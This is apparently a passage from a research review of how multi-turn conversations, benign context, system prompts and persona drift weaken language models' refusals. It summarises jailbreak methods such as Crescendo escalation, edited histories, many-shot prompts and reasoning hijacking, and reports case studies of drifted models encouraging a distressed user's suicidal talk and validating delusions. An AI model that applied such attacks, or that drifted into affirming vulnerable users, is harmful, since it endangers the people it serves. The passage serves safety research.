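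The results show that the number of earlier turns is a poor guide to their influence. A short history that sets up the request can have more effect than a long one about other subjects. But the gap doesn't show that one invented exchange is fourteen times as powerful as many, because the priming attack also reworded the request, gave it a legitimate-sounding purpose, and used up to three different dialogues for each request. Rewording can be very effective without any history, as it was in Chowdhury and colleagues' single-turn role-play prompts.

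When Ma and colleagues added phrases of thanks from the user to an invented history of 32 examples, the jailbreak success rate on Llama-3.1-8B rose from 31.9% to 46.0%. The phrases are harmless on their own, but here they express approval of harmful answers, so they are not benign context. The researchers tried several positions for the phrases and reported the best result, which probably inflates the gain somewhat.

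### Escalation

An attacker can escalate a conversation without inventing earlier turns. Crescendo, which Russinovich, Salem and Eldan introduced in 2024, begins with a harmless question and moves towards the harmful request in small steps. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (Salmani and Lewis, 2026) reports that the automated version succeeds on most tasks in fewer than five turns.

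Reported success rates for Crescendo vary widely, even on one model. For GPT-4o on HarmBench, Miao and colleagues report 62.0%, while Chen and colleagues report 46.0%. Chen and colleagues also report 100% on AdvBench. Besides the test set, the attacker's messages and the number of turns probably affect these rates. An automated attacker writes new messages in every run, and each turn gives the model another chance to comply.

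Most escalation attacks stop once they succeed, so they reveal little about how a model behaves if the pressure continues. Salmani and Lewis continued past that point, using conversations where one copy of a model played a persistent user with a harmful aim and another copy played the assistant. They tested three open models with two opening requests, one for specialised medical advice and one about building weapons. A safety classifier, Llama Guard 4, labelled every reply.

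They measured length as depth, which counts the messages of both speakers after the opening request. Depth 11 is therefore the assistant's sixth reply, and depth 101 is its fifty-first. For the short conversations, they generated two versions of every message and followed all the branches, repeating the process ten times. For the long ones, they sampled 2,500 conversations for each model and request. The table shows the share of replies labelled safe, in per cent:

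| Model | Opening request | First reply | Depth 11 | Depth 101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | Medical | 90 | 46 | 28 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Weapons | 100 | 55 | 38 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Medical | 100 | 43 | 22 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Weapons | 100 | 61 | 44 |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | Medical | 85 | 38 | 15 |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | Weapons | 100 | 52 | 36 |

The safe share fell by 39 to 57 percentage points over the first six replies and by another 16 to 23 over the next 45, so a test of five or six turns would have caught most of the decline.

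Salmani and Lewis also ran the classifier on the simulated user's messages, to check whether the user becoming more aggressive over time, rather than the conversation history, could explain the decline in safety. The share of safe user messages generally rose while the assistant's replies became less safe, so more openly harmful messages can't account for the decline. But a user can still pursue a harmful aim through messages that look harmless to a classifier, for instance by asking for more detail on something the assistant has already said.

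Salmani and Lewis warn that their results don't show that accumulated context is the only cause. Conversation length, the user's messages and the assistant's earlier answers all changed together. The classifier may also judge a reply more harshly when the conversation around it is harmful. A useful control would be an equally long harmless conversation followed by the same harmful request. Without it, the experiment can't separate the effect of pressure from that of persona drift, which can occur without an adversary.

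### Editing the history

Researchers can test whether earlier turns cause compliance by changing those turns and keeping the final request the same. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction*, did this with an escalation attack of up to seven turns. The attack gives the model a professional role, softens the request and adapts each new turn to the last reply. When the model refuses, the attack replaces the refusal in the stored history with a harmless reply. The history the model receives is therefore partly invented and more compliant than the real one.

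Under the full attack, Llama-3-8B fulfilled 94.0% of the requests in JailbreakBench, another test set. Removing the history lowered the success rate by 25.5%, more than removing any other part, but the rate was still about 70%. The role, the softened wording and the repeated tries were therefore enough for most of the requests.

The model's activations show a similar pattern. Li, Zhang and colleagues measured the position of Llama-3-8B's activations along a refusal direction, where a higher value means the model is closer to refusing. The value was 2.35 for the plain harmful request, 0.13 after the first turn of the attack, 0.08 after the second and −0.008 after the third. About 94% of the fall came in the first turn, before the model had made any concessions, so the opening of this attack did more to suppress refusal than the later turns did.

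The researchers note that harmless conversations, such as technical discussions and creative writing, also score low along this direction because they contain nothing to refuse. A low score during an ordinary conversation therefore doesn't by itself indicate that the model would comply with a later harmful request.

Li, Zhang and colleagues edited the conversation history while keeping the final request the same, so any differences in compliance must come from the earlier context. They shuffled the earlier turns, cut each one to 30% or 50% of its length, or kept only the last one or two. Each change lowered compliance. Keeping the last two turns lowered it more than keeping only the last one, so a longer history did not always produce more compliance.

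Shuffling the turns weakened the escalation attack, whereas Ma and colleagues found that a successful many-shot jailbreak still worked after they reordered its examples. Invented examples don't depend on one another, so each can count as evidence in any position, but the turns of an escalation build on earlier ones, and shuffling destroys that progression. Shuffling may also make the conversation confusing. And because the original order was chosen to succeed, almost any change could have weakened the attack.

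Adding a refusal is more informative than damaging the history, because it tests a particular kind of context. Li, Zhang and colleagues inserted a refusal at the beginning, middle or end of the conversation, and compliance fell in every case. It fell most when the refusal came late or replaced the opening turn. This shows that context can also protect a model, not only weaken it. The result fits Chen and colleagues' finding that a refusal after the request works far better than one before it.

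An earlier refusal in the conversation can help a model refuse again, but one that the assistant then abandons can teach it to comply. Ma and colleagues wrote invented exchanges in which the assistant first refuses, the user objects and the assistant then complies. Adding these to a prompt with 32 examples raised the jailbreak success rate on Llama-3.1-8B from 31.9% to 40.6%.

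## Harmless text and ordinary instructions as context

Benign context contains no harmful requests or content, unlike the histories used in many-shot jailbreaking and escalation. It can be a novel, a maths lesson or a system prompt with an instruction to use a cheerful tone.

This definition depends on what the text contains, not why it is there. An attacker might choose an encyclopaedia article because it makes a model more likely to fulfil the harmful request next to it, while a student might paste in the same article for an essay, and the article has the same effect either way. But attackers can select the harmless text that works best, so their success rates, like those for optimised strings, are a poor guide to how often ordinary text weakens refusal.

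Harmless text could weaken refusal in several ways. A long context might weaken it through length alone, or only if the text is relevant to the request. An ordinary instruction, such as "act as a tutor," might change how the model responds to requests in general. A demanding task might make the model less able to detect the harm in a request. Most experiments change more than one of these factors at once.

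### Relevant text around a request

Shah, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreaking in the Haystack*, combined harmful requests with long, harmless passages on related subjects. A language model wrote the passages in the style of a textbook or encyclopaedia, using up to five keywords from each request. The passages were not allowed to contain the answer. The researchers used 80 HarmBench requests, and a trained classifier judged whether each answer fulfilled the request. They also tested PAIR and many-shot jailbreaking. The table gives the attack success rates in per cent:

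| Model | Plain request | Relevant text | PAIR | Many-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 23.7 | 58.8 | 22.0 | 45.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 23.7 | 42.5 | 34.6 | 22.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 23 | 29 | 15.3 | 50.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 58 | 54.5 | 41.3 | 12.5 |

The relevant text raised the success rate by 35 percentage points on Llama and 19 on Qwen. The gain on Gemini was about five requests out of 80. Mistral refused less often with the relevant text, but the success rate fell slightly. Shah and colleagues point out that their method beat the other two attacks on Mistral, but the plain request beat all three.

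The number of tries doesn't explain the gains. Shah and colleagues estimated each request's chance of success from 100 runs and compared attacks that used the same total number of tokens. With a budget of B tokens, a request of about 100 tokens and L tokens of added text, the number of tries is

N = B ÷ (100 + L).

A total of 10,000 tokens is enough for either 100 plain attempts or nine attempts with 1,000 tokens of relevant text each, and the nine attempts succeeded more often. With 50,000 tokens, the best choice was about five attempts with 10,000 tokens of relevant text each.

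Relevance seems to matter, because irrelevant text had much less effect on Llama-3.1-8B, the only model tested with it. But the irrelevant text was HTML, the code behind web pages, so it differed from the passages in form as well as subject. The prompt with the relevant text also included an instruction to base the answer on the passage, which turns a bare request into a task about a document. Irrelevant prose with the same instruction would have been a better control.

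The position of the request also mattered. With 20,000 tokens of text, requests succeeded most often on both Llama and Qwen when they came at the start of the prompt. On Llama, the success rate fell steadily as the request moved towards the end. On Qwen, it was lowest when the request was in the middle, where the model also refused least, probably because it overlooked the request. A web-browsing agent built on GPT-4o also complied more often when the harmful goal came first. Shah and colleagues suggest two explanations, neither of which they tested: a distant request may have less influence on the answer, and in safety training a refusal usually comes directly after the harmful request.

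In an ordinary conversation, the harmless turns come first and the harmful request comes last. Relevant text had the least effect on Llama when the request came last, so the 58.8% figure is weak evidence about a request at the end of a long chat. Shah and colleagues do mention early tests in which OpenAI's o3 refused a harmful task when asked directly but was more likely to comply when the task was part of a long history, though they give no rates.

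### Harmless examples under a malicious instruction

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, put the text before the request, as in a conversation. They filled up to 128,000 tokens with harmful questions and answers, harmless questions and answers, essays, or "lorem ipsum" (meaningless placeholder text). They used 50 requests that models had refused under an ordinary instruction. The table shows success rates in per cent, for the longest context in every column except the first.

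| Model | Malicious instruction only | With harmful Q&A | With harmless Q&A | With essays | With dummy text | Harmful Q&A, ordinary instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10 | 87 | 71 | 68 | 18 | 92 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 36 | 14 | 4 | 16 | 27 | 22 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 7 | 4 | 3 | 9 | 7 | 4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 6 | 0 | 2 | 9 | 7 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 3 | 85 | 33 | 15 | 95 | 78 |

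Kim and colleagues conclude that successful attacks don't need harmful examples and that context length is the main factor. However, every prompt with harmless text opened with a malicious role instruction telling the model that its safety rules no longer applied, so the experiments don't isolate the effect of harmless text.

Length also doesn't explain the results for shorter contexts. On Llama-3.1-70B, the malicious instruction alone succeeded 3% of the time. Adding one harmless exchange, only about 250 tokens long, raised the rate to 83%, and adding eight raised it to 90%. Eight harmful exchanges raised it only to 4%. Perhaps the instruction on its own is easy to recognise as an attack, and a harmless exchange makes the conversation look more ordinary.

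More text could also reduce jailbreak success. With essays in the context, the success rate on Llama-3.1-8B rose from 4% at about 500 tokens to 44% at 8,000, then fell to zero at 128,000.

Kim and colleagues tested the ordinary instruction, which asked the model to be a helpful chatbot, only with harmful examples. Up to about 32,000 tokens, at most 6% of requests succeeded on any of the six models. At 128,000 tokens, the rate rose to 92% on Qwen2.5-7B and 78% on Llama-3.1-70B, but stayed at or below 4% on three other models. These jumps happened near the longest input the models support, so they may reflect a general breakdown. The judge's instructions also treated agreement as a sign of harm, so some successes may have been responses that agreed without giving useful help.

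The study therefore shows that harmless text can make a malicious instruction much more or less effective. It doesn't show what harmless text does under an ordinary instruction, which is the condition that matters most for benign drift.

Instruction training may explain why harmless examples sometimes worked better than harmful ones. Harmful examples were more effective on Llama-3.1-8B before instruction training, as expected if examples serve as evidence of how the assistant behaves, but harmless examples were more effective afterward. The training may have taught the model to resist harmful examples in particular, without making it more robust to other text.

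### Length without a jailbreak

To measure the effect of length, researchers need to add unrelated text to a harmful request and change nothing else. Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) came close to this in *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* They inserted 100 AdvBench requests at random points in text from unrelated books, then used a neutral question to ask the model to act on the inserted material. A language model scored the answers from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as unsafe.

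Averaged over 15 models, the share of safe answers was 100% without book text, 96% with 16,000 tokens of it and 95% with 64,000. Gemini 3 Flash accounted for more than half of the fall, dropping from 100% to 55%. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 stayed at 100%. These figures may slightly overstate how often models refused, because an answer also counted as safe if the model overlooked the request. In a harmless version of the task, GPT-OSS-20B found the inserted request 95% of the time without book text but 75% with 64,000 tokens.

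A longer context can also change how often a model refuses without making it more dangerous. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) tested AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks, on harmful tasks and similar harmless ones. They added up to 200,000 tokens of random text after the task. GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% to 40%. Grok 4 Fast's rate started at about 80% and fell to 10% according to the paper's abstract, or by half according to its results section. GPT-5 kept refusing at a high rate.

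The agents also became worse at harmless tasks. GPT-4.1-nano's score dropped from 80% to 40%, and Grok 4 Fast's fell to zero. Grok refused less often, but it could no longer complete the tasks, harmful or not. Hadeliya and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4.1-nano's additional refusals may not have come from its safety training.

GPT-4.1-nano completed more of the harmful tasks when the added text was coherent than when it was random tokens, and the fewest when it described other tasks. Performance declined more slowly for both GPT-4.1-nano and Grok 4 Fast when the text came before the task. Earlier conversation also comes before the request, so the results for text placed after the task probably exaggerate the effect of a long chat.

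### Harmful aims scattered through a long context

Fu and colleagues also split each request into fragments that were incomplete on their own, so the model had to combine them to work out the harmful aim. The fragments together express a harmful request, so they aren't benign context, but the experiment shows how much of a failure in a long context is due to the context's length.

Without book text, 55% of answers to the scattered requests were safe, compared with 100% when the request appeared in one piece. The share fell to 43% at 16,000 tokens and 42% at 64,000. Having to infer the aim therefore lowered the share by 45 percentage points, and the added text lowered it by only another 13. At the longest length, the share of safe answers was 78% for GPT-5.2, 52% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 15% for Gemini 3 Pro. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, longer contexts raised the share from 8% to 22%.

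The models could usually combine the fragments correctly. GPT-OSS-20B did so for harmless requests in at least 95% of cases at every context length. When the model could reason only briefly, it often inferred a harmful aim but did not identify it as harmful. Raising the reasoning effort from low to high increased GPT-OSS-120B's share of safe answers at 64,000 tokens from 12% to 63%.

### Harmless work before a harmful request

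Two attacks make the model write a lot of harmless text before it reaches the harmful part. In *Sugar-Coated Poison*, Wu, Xiong and colleagues (2025) get the model to write about a harmless subject and then lead it towards harmful content. The attack succeeded on an average of 87.2% of AdvBench requests across six older models, with success rates from 46.2% on Llama 3.1 405B to 100% on DeepSeek-R1.

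The attack worked better after 512 tokens of harmless writing than after 256. Wu and colleagues attribute this to attention, the mechanism a model uses to draw on earlier tokens. In a Llama 3 model with eight billion parameters, attention to the second half of the prompt fell almost to zero as the model wrote more. This fits their explanation, but they didn't change the attention to see whether the model would refuse again. Every prompt also contained an adversarial instruction, so we can't attribute the attack's success to the harmless writing alone.

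*Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (Zhao, Fu and colleagues, 2025) puts a long puzzle before the harmful request so that a reasoning model works through the puzzle first. On 100 HarmBench requests, the attack succeeded 94% of the time on Claude 4 Sonnet and o4-mini, 99% on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 100% on Grok 3 Mini. A second model repeatedly rewrote the puzzle prompt based on the target's responses, so these rates also reflect a search for effective wording.

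In a smaller test without the full attack, longer reasoning also went with more compliance with harmful requests. The open model s1-32B complied with 27% of them when the researchers cut its reasoning short, 51% with reasoning of normal length and 80% when the prompt asked for longer reasoning. But the full attack showed no clear trend on GPT-5-mini, where it succeeded 72%, 76% and 68% of the time at minimal, low and high reasoning effort.

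These results seem to conflict with those of Fu and colleagues, who found that more reasoning made models safer. Reasoning may help a model recognise harm when it is about the request, but make harm harder to recognise when it is about an unrelated puzzle. This can't fully explain the result on s1-32B, which was prompted only to reason more, with no puzzle added.

The most direct evidence for distraction comes from measurements inside Qwen3-14B. Zhao and colleagues placed the same puzzle before every request and cut the model's reasoning about it to lengths between 1,000 and 47,000 tokens. As the reasoning grew longer, activations for harmful requests moved less far along a refusal direction, while those for harmless requests hardly changed. The researchers call this refusal dilution. Removing the direction from the activations raised the attack success rate on plain harmful requests from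 11% to 91%, which shows that it affects this model's behaviour.

Refusal dilution is a plausible way for harmless text to weaken refusal. But a weaker refusal signal doesn't necessarily lead to compliance, as the many-shot experiments showed. Zhao and colleagues also didn't compare the puzzle with an equally long but undemanding text, so the effect could come from length as much as distraction.

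### Ordinary system prompts

Park and colleagues tested ordinary instructions by keeping each attack fixed and changing only the system prompt. They used five short prompts from earlier personality research, one for each of the "Big Five" traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. The conscientiousness prompt describes someone organised, disciplined and cautious. None of the prompts mentions harmful requests or refusal.

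The researchers first prepared three attacks against seven open models in their default state: PAIR, AutoDAN, and the random search that Andriushchenko and colleagues introduced. They then sent exactly the same attack text under each system prompt. The tests used 50 AdvBench requests at temperature zero, and GPT-4 had to give an answer the highest possible score for it to count as a success. Some of the results, in per cent:

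| Model and attack | Default | Openness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Neuroticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, random search | 2 | 14 | 58 | 16 | 10 | 44 |
| Llama-2-13B, random search | 14 | 38 | 14 | 18 | 6 | 22 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, random search | 90 | 82 | 86 | 38 | 52 | 72 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, AutoDAN | 54 | 58 | 42 | 36 | 2 | 48 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, PAIR | 8 | 16 | 14 | 12 | 14 | 18 |

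Across all 105 combinations of model, attack and personality, the personality prompts raised the success rate above the default by an average of only about 0.4 percentage points. At least one of the five prompts raised the rate for 18 of the 21 pairs of model and attack, with the largest increase from 2% to 58%. The count of 18 makes the effect look more one-sided than it was, because it uses only the highest of five results for each pair. For half of those 18 pairs, the largest increase was no more than four points, or two requests. At least one prompt lowered the rate for 12 of the 21 pairs, once from 54% to 2%.

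The personality prompts had large effects on some attacks but hardly any effect on average. No trait was safe or dangerous across all attacks. The conscientiousness prompt raised the random search's success rate on Llama-2-7B by 56 points but didn't raise AutoDAN's on the same model.

Without an attack, the success rate was 0% in every state on every model, so a personality prompt alone never made a model fulfil a plain harmful request. With 50 requests per condition, the test could have missed a small effect, but it rules out one nearly as large as the changes seen with attacks.

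The increase from 2% to 58% was similar on all 520 AdvBench requests, from 1.5% to 53.9%. It did not appear on two other test sets, MaliciousInstruct and JailbreakBench, where the same kind of attack on Llama-2-7B failed completely in all six states. On most of the other models, the personality prompts usually lowered the rate on these two test sets. These additional rates measure only whether the model refused. The default rate of 2% was unusually low because of the temperature setting. At a temperature of 1, it rose to 20%, and the differences between the states became smaller.

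Park and colleagues then tried 15 role prompts that people had shared online, such as "English Tutor" and "Data Analyst". They chose the 15 at random from 51 suitable prompts, whereas an attacker would pick the most effective ones. They used the random-search attack on two models. On Llama-2-13B, the success rate ranged from 4% with the performance engineer prompt to 64% with the philosophy tutor prompt, compared with a default of 14%. On Llama-2-7B, all 15 prompts raised the success rate from the default of 2% to between 10% and 86%, with an average of 52%.

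On one model, 20 different system prompts all raised the success rate, but the cause may be the presence of a system prompt rather than its content. The attack text was prepared without a system prompt, and the study had no neutral one for comparison. Content clearly mattered on Llama-2-13B, though, where prompts of similar length had opposite effects.

A test with paraphrases also shows that meaning matters. The researchers reworded each personality prompt in ten ways and repeated the random-search attack on Llama-2-13B. The average success rates were 46.8% for openness, 36.8% for neuroticism, 34.8% for extraversion, 20.0% for conscientiousness and 18.4% for agreeableness, the same order as with the original prompts. The trait accounted for about 74% of the variance. Wording also made a difference, since all five averages were 6 to 17 points higher than the rates for the original prompts.

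To summarise how much a model's robustness depends on its state, Park and colleagues propose a State Sensitivity Indicator:

SSI = 1 − 2 × (standard deviation of the attack success rate across states),

with the rates written as fractions. A value of 1 means that the rate is the same in every state. Under the random-search attack, Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B had similar default success rates, 88% and 90%, but their SSI values were 0.88 and 0.62. A test in the default state alone would have missed this difference.

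The model's activations also varied with the state. For Llama-2-13B under the random-search attack, Park and colleagues recorded the activations at the last token before the answer and trained a simple classifier on them to predict whether the attack would succeed. The direction it learned separated successes from failures with an AUROC of 0.97, meaning that a randomly chosen success scored higher than a randomly chosen failure 97% of the time. Each state's average position along this direction had a correlation of 0.94 with its attack success rate.

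The same 50 requests appeared in all six states, so the classifier may partly have learned which requests were easy. That can't explain the correlation across states, since every state had the same requests. The direction also worked less well on new prompts, with an AUROC of 0.89 and a correlation of 0.61 for the 15 role prompts. The researchers didn't change the activations along this direction, so they don't claim that it causes the attacks to succeed.

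The kind of harm also mattered. On Llama-2-7B, 67% of requests for terrorist content failed in every state, compared with 12% of requests for malicious software. Park and colleagues studied only states created by a system prompt and left states that develop over a conversation to future work.

### Separating the causes

The evidence that length alone makes jailbreaks more likely to succeed is weak. Unrelated text had little effect on explicit requests in most models, and very long contexts also made models worse at ordinary tasks. Relevance may explain much of the increase on Llama-3.1-8B, but the evidence comes from one comparison between prose and HTML, and the effect was strongest in a position that doesn't occur in ordinary chats. Distraction has a plausible mechanism, but the experiments haven't separated its effect from that of length or of the attacks that use it.

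The evidence is strongest for instructions, because Park and colleagues kept the rest of the prompt the same. In Kim and colleagues' study, harmless text may similarly have changed how well an existing attack worked. In both studies, the benign context acted together with adversarial text. Only one of them also tested benign context with plain harmful requests, and none of those requests succeeded.

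## Persona drift in ordinary conversations

A system prompt sets a model's state before a conversation starts. The conversation may then change that state, even if nobody tells the model to behave differently. Persona drift is a model's movement away from its default assistant character during a conversation. Benign drift is a change in the model's behaviour or internal state that benign context alone causes. Either can occur without the other. A harmless conversation might make a model less likely to refuse while it still sounds like an assistant, and a jailbreak can cause persona drift that isn't benign.

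### A conversation about grief

Suppose someone whose mother has died spends an evening telling a model about her. They are sincere, ask for nothing harmful and give the model no role to play. If the model's behaviour changes, escalation towards a harmful request can't be the cause. In the long conversations that Salmani and Lewis simulated, earlier harmful requests and partial concessions stayed in the context and may have encouraged more of them, but this conversation contains neither.

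The case is still hard to classify. The model's replies will probably become warmer and more personal, which may be what the person needs, so the change in tone isn't in itself a failure. Someone who wants comfort may also treat the model as a friend, which comes close to giving it a role without saying so. And if the person starts talking about wanting to die, the context is no longer clearly benign, even though they are as sincere as before.

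Researchers also use "persona drift" to mean the gradual loss of a role that a system prompt assigned, which is how *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) defines it. The two kinds of drift can go in opposite directions. For example, a model that starts a conversation as a vampire and ends it sounding like an ordinary assistant has lost its assigned persona but returned to its default one.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Persona Drift in Language Model Dialogs*, measured how chatbots lose an assigned role during a conversation. They gave two copies of a chatbot different system prompts, such as an instruction to reply in French or to be joyful, and let them talk for eight rounds. At each round, they replaced a message with a test question and scored the answer with a short program. Across 200 pairs of prompts, LLaMA2-chat-70B gradually stopped following its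 own prompt and began to follow the other copy's.

Li, Liu and colleagues suspect that drift occurs because the model's attention to the system prompt declines as the conversation grows. In one part of a smaller Llama 2 model, the share of attention on the system prompt stayed level within each reply and dropped sharply between turns. This decline coincided with the drift, but that doesn't show it caused the drift. The explanation also can't account for drift in a model that never had a system prompt.

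### How to measure distance from the default

To build the Assistant Axis, Lu and colleagues had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B each play 275 roles, from "reviewer" to "ghost", and answer 240 questions under five prompts per role. One question was about the model's view of people who take credit for others' work. Another language model picked out the answers that were fully in character. For each role with at least ten such answers, the researchers averaged the activations over all the tokens in those answers to get one vector for the role.

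They then averaged the activations for the model's answers to the same questions in its default character. If a is this default average and r₁ to rₙ are the role vectors, the axis is

v = a − (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ) ÷ n.

To locate a later answer on the axis, they averaged its activations, h, and projected the result onto v:

position = (h · v) ÷ |v|,

where |v| is the length of v. A higher value means that the answer is closer to the default character.

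Subtracting one average from another always produces some direction, even if that direction captures nothing important. But Lu and colleagues found a similar direction in all three models when they looked for the main way the role vectors differ from one another, without using the default answers. Reviewers, consultants and analysts were near one end, and ghosts, bards and tricksters were near the other. When they pushed activations away from the default, the models more often claimed to be human or to have another identity. When pushed further, Llama and Gemma wrote mystical, poetic prose. The axis therefore measures how far a model has moved from its assistant character, not how dangerous the model is.

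Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, rebuilt the axis for Qwen 3 32B with only 30 roles and 50 questions. The rebuilt axis had a cosine similarity of 0.964 to the published one, where 1 means the same direction. This is good evidence that the axis doesn't depend on the exact list of roles, at least in this model and in English. Yoo and colleagues did not repeat the experiment on drift in conversations.

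### Which conversations cause drift

For that experiment, Lu and colleagues had language models play human users in four kinds of conversation: coding help, writing help, therapy-like talk and philosophical discussion about AI. They wrote five users for each kind, such as a perfectionist graduate student who wants to talk late at night when no therapist is available. Each user had 20 topics, which gave 100 conversations per kind, each up to 15 turns long. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2 each played the users with all three models under test, for a total of 3,600 conversations. The models under test had no system prompt, so forgetting one could not explain any drift.

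All three models stayed near their default character in coding and writing conversations, except that Gemma drifted somewhat in writing conversations, probably because some users asked for a particular literary voice. Therapy-like and philosophical conversations moved all three models away from the default, whichever model played the user. Philosophical conversations had the largest effect on Llama.

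The pattern is consistent, but the results are averages over many conversations, so they don't show how many individual conversations drifted. The simulated users also had instructions to play a human "for the purpose of evoking interesting persona behavior". This may have made the drift larger than it would be with real people, but it can't easily explain the difference between topics, because the coding conversations used the same instructions. Lu and colleagues had people check that the transcripts seemed natural, and they recommend repeating the experiment with human users.

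A simulated user can also drift and make the other model drift too. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had pairs of models debate controversial topics for 20 turns. When a model debated a copy of itself, its text settled into a style typical of that model, whatever the topic. When different models debated, they influenced each other unequally. Claude Haiku strongly affected its partners, while GPT-4.1 nano was easily affected. Ko and Geiping compared the models' text, not their activations, so the results don't show movement along the Assistant Axis. They do show why it was useful that Lu and colleagues tried three simulated users, since the influence of any single one can't explain the drift.

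Coding conversations may not stay stable beyond 15 turns. *ContextEcho* (2026), a benchmark for persona drift in long coding sessions with AI agents, includes answers that a judge scored as drifting from the usual helpful-assistant style. It also checks whether a model still follows a simple instruction to output one command and nothing else. Failing that check would inconvenience a programmer, but it isn't evidence that the model is less likely to refuse harmful requests.

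The content of the text seems to matter more than its length. Sandhan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Jailbreaking in Large Language Models*, gave eight models a personality in the system prompt, then tried to reverse it with text in the user's turn. On one personality questionnaire, invented answers expressing the opposite traits moved GPT-4o's scores by 89.9% of the largest possible change. Unrelated filler, such as code and legal fragments, did not move those scores, and it moved no model's scores by more than 7.1% on any of three questionnaires. However, the experiment measured an assigned personality, and code fragments do not represent ordinary conversation well.

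### Whether drift outlasts the subject

Drift can affect how a model answers a later harmful request only if it lasts until that request. To study what moves a model along the axis, Lu and colleagues turned about 15,000 user messages per model into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning. They then used each embedding to predict the position of the model's next answer. The predictions accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in position (R² of 0.53 to 0.77), but only 10% of the variation in the change in position since the previous answer (R² of 0.10).

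The model's answers tended to be far from the default after users made emotional disclosures, demanded that it describe its own experience, challenged how it talked about itself, or requested a specific authorial voice. Its answers tended to be close to the default after technical questions, small well-defined tasks, editing requests and practical how-to questions.

Drift looks more like a response to what the user has just said than a gradual build-up. If each sad message pushed the model one step further from its default, the message would predict the change in the model's position well, and it doesn't. The person grieving for their mother might therefore get the default assistant back by asking for help with a spreadsheet. A harmful request could have the same effect, because many harmful requests are also practical how-to questions, so drift may vanish just when it would matter for a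 jailbreak.

The regression can't settle this, however. A message about a dead parent almost certainly comes from a therapy-like conversation, so its embedding also carries information about what came before. Some of the 53% to 77% may therefore be an effect of the earlier conversation. The low figure for changes is also ambiguous, because if a model moved away from its default early and stayed there, most later changes would be random fluctuations that no message could predict well. To separate the explanations, researchers would have to send the same message after different conversations.

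One of Lu and colleagues' case studies comes closer to doing this. They used a jailbreak to make Qwen play an information broker involved in insider trading. Further questions about the character's background moved the model further from its default, and requests for ordinary explanations moved it back. Once enough explanations had returned it to the normal range, it refused a request about a fake passport in half of the repeated runs, whereas it had consistently answered the earlier harmful questions.

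This supports the idea that ordinary questions can reverse drift. But in the other half of the runs Qwen did not refuse, even though its position on the axis looked normal. Something from the earlier conversation may still have affected it, perhaps the jailbreak itself, which remained in the context. A position in the normal range therefore does not guarantee that the model will refuse. The case is also a single conversation that began with an adversarial prompt, so it is weak evidence about how long natural drift lasts.

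### From drift to harmful answers

Lu and colleagues ran the experiment closest to the question of benign drift. It was a two-turn test in which the first turn gave the model a role and a harmless question, and the second asked a harmful question. They followed each of 2,750 first turns separately with 440 harmful questions. Distance from the default persona correlated with harmful answers at 0.39 to 0.52, so it accounted for roughly 15% to 27% of the variation in harmful answers between first turns.

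This shows that a model's state before a harmful question helps predict its answer to some extent. But every conversation began with an assigned role, and none involved natural drift. The role was in the system prompt, so it still applied when the harmful question arrived. An instruction to play a demon could itself lead the model to answer as one on the second turn, wherever its activations were on the first. The person talking about their mother gives no such instruction. The correlation may come largely from the roles, and the position of the activations may only indicate which kind of role the model was playing.

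The test also added no separate jailbreak to the harmful question. In Park and colleagues' experiments, ordinary system prompts changed the success of some attacks but never made a model fulfil a plain harmful request. If natural drift works similarly, its effect might appear only when an attack follows it, so this test could have missed it.

Changing a model's activations directly while keeping the text the same can show whether position itself has an effect. When Lu and colleagues pushed activations away from the default during persona jailbreaks, harmful answers became only slightly more common. Yoo and colleagues found the same imbalance with another persona jailbreak in nine languages. Without any change, 51.1% of Qwen's answers were clearly harmful. Pushing the model away from the default raised this share to 57.7%, and pushing it towards the default lowered it to 22.9%.

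Moving towards the default reduced jailbreak success much more than moving away increased it, but the jailbreaks had already given the models a harmful character and succeeded more than half the time, which left less room for an increase. Neither experiment shows how moving away from the default would affect a model that would otherwise refuse.

Drifted models can also cause harm without any harmful request. In one of Lu and colleagues' case studies, a simulated user in distress became attached to Llama, which gradually presented itself as a special companion. When the user talked about leaving the world behind, Llama encouraged the idea and did not respond to it as a mental health emergency. In another conversation, a user's family was worried about the user's belief that the AI was conscious, but Qwen told the user that they were not losing touch with reality.

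These are serious failures, and the first is close to what could go wrong in a conversation about grief. But the model agreed with a vulnerable person rather than fulfilling a request it should have refused, so they aren't jailbreaks. A model could fail in this way and still refuse to explain how to build a weapon. The researchers chose conversations that might lead to worrying answers, so the cases show that such failures can happen but can't be used to estimate how often.

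### Activation capping

If leaving the default character contributes to harmful answers, keeping the model near it should reduce them. Lu and colleagues tested this with activation capping, which sets a minimum position on the Assistant Axis while the model runs. Take v to have length 1, and let h be the activations at one layer and τ the minimum. The rule is

h ← h − v × min(h · v − τ, 0).

If the position h · v is at or above τ, the second term is zero and the activations don't change. If τ is 5 and the position is 3, the rule adds 2v, which raises the position to 5 and leaves the rest of the activations unchanged. Constant steering, by contrast, pushes every answer in the same direction, including those that were already normal.

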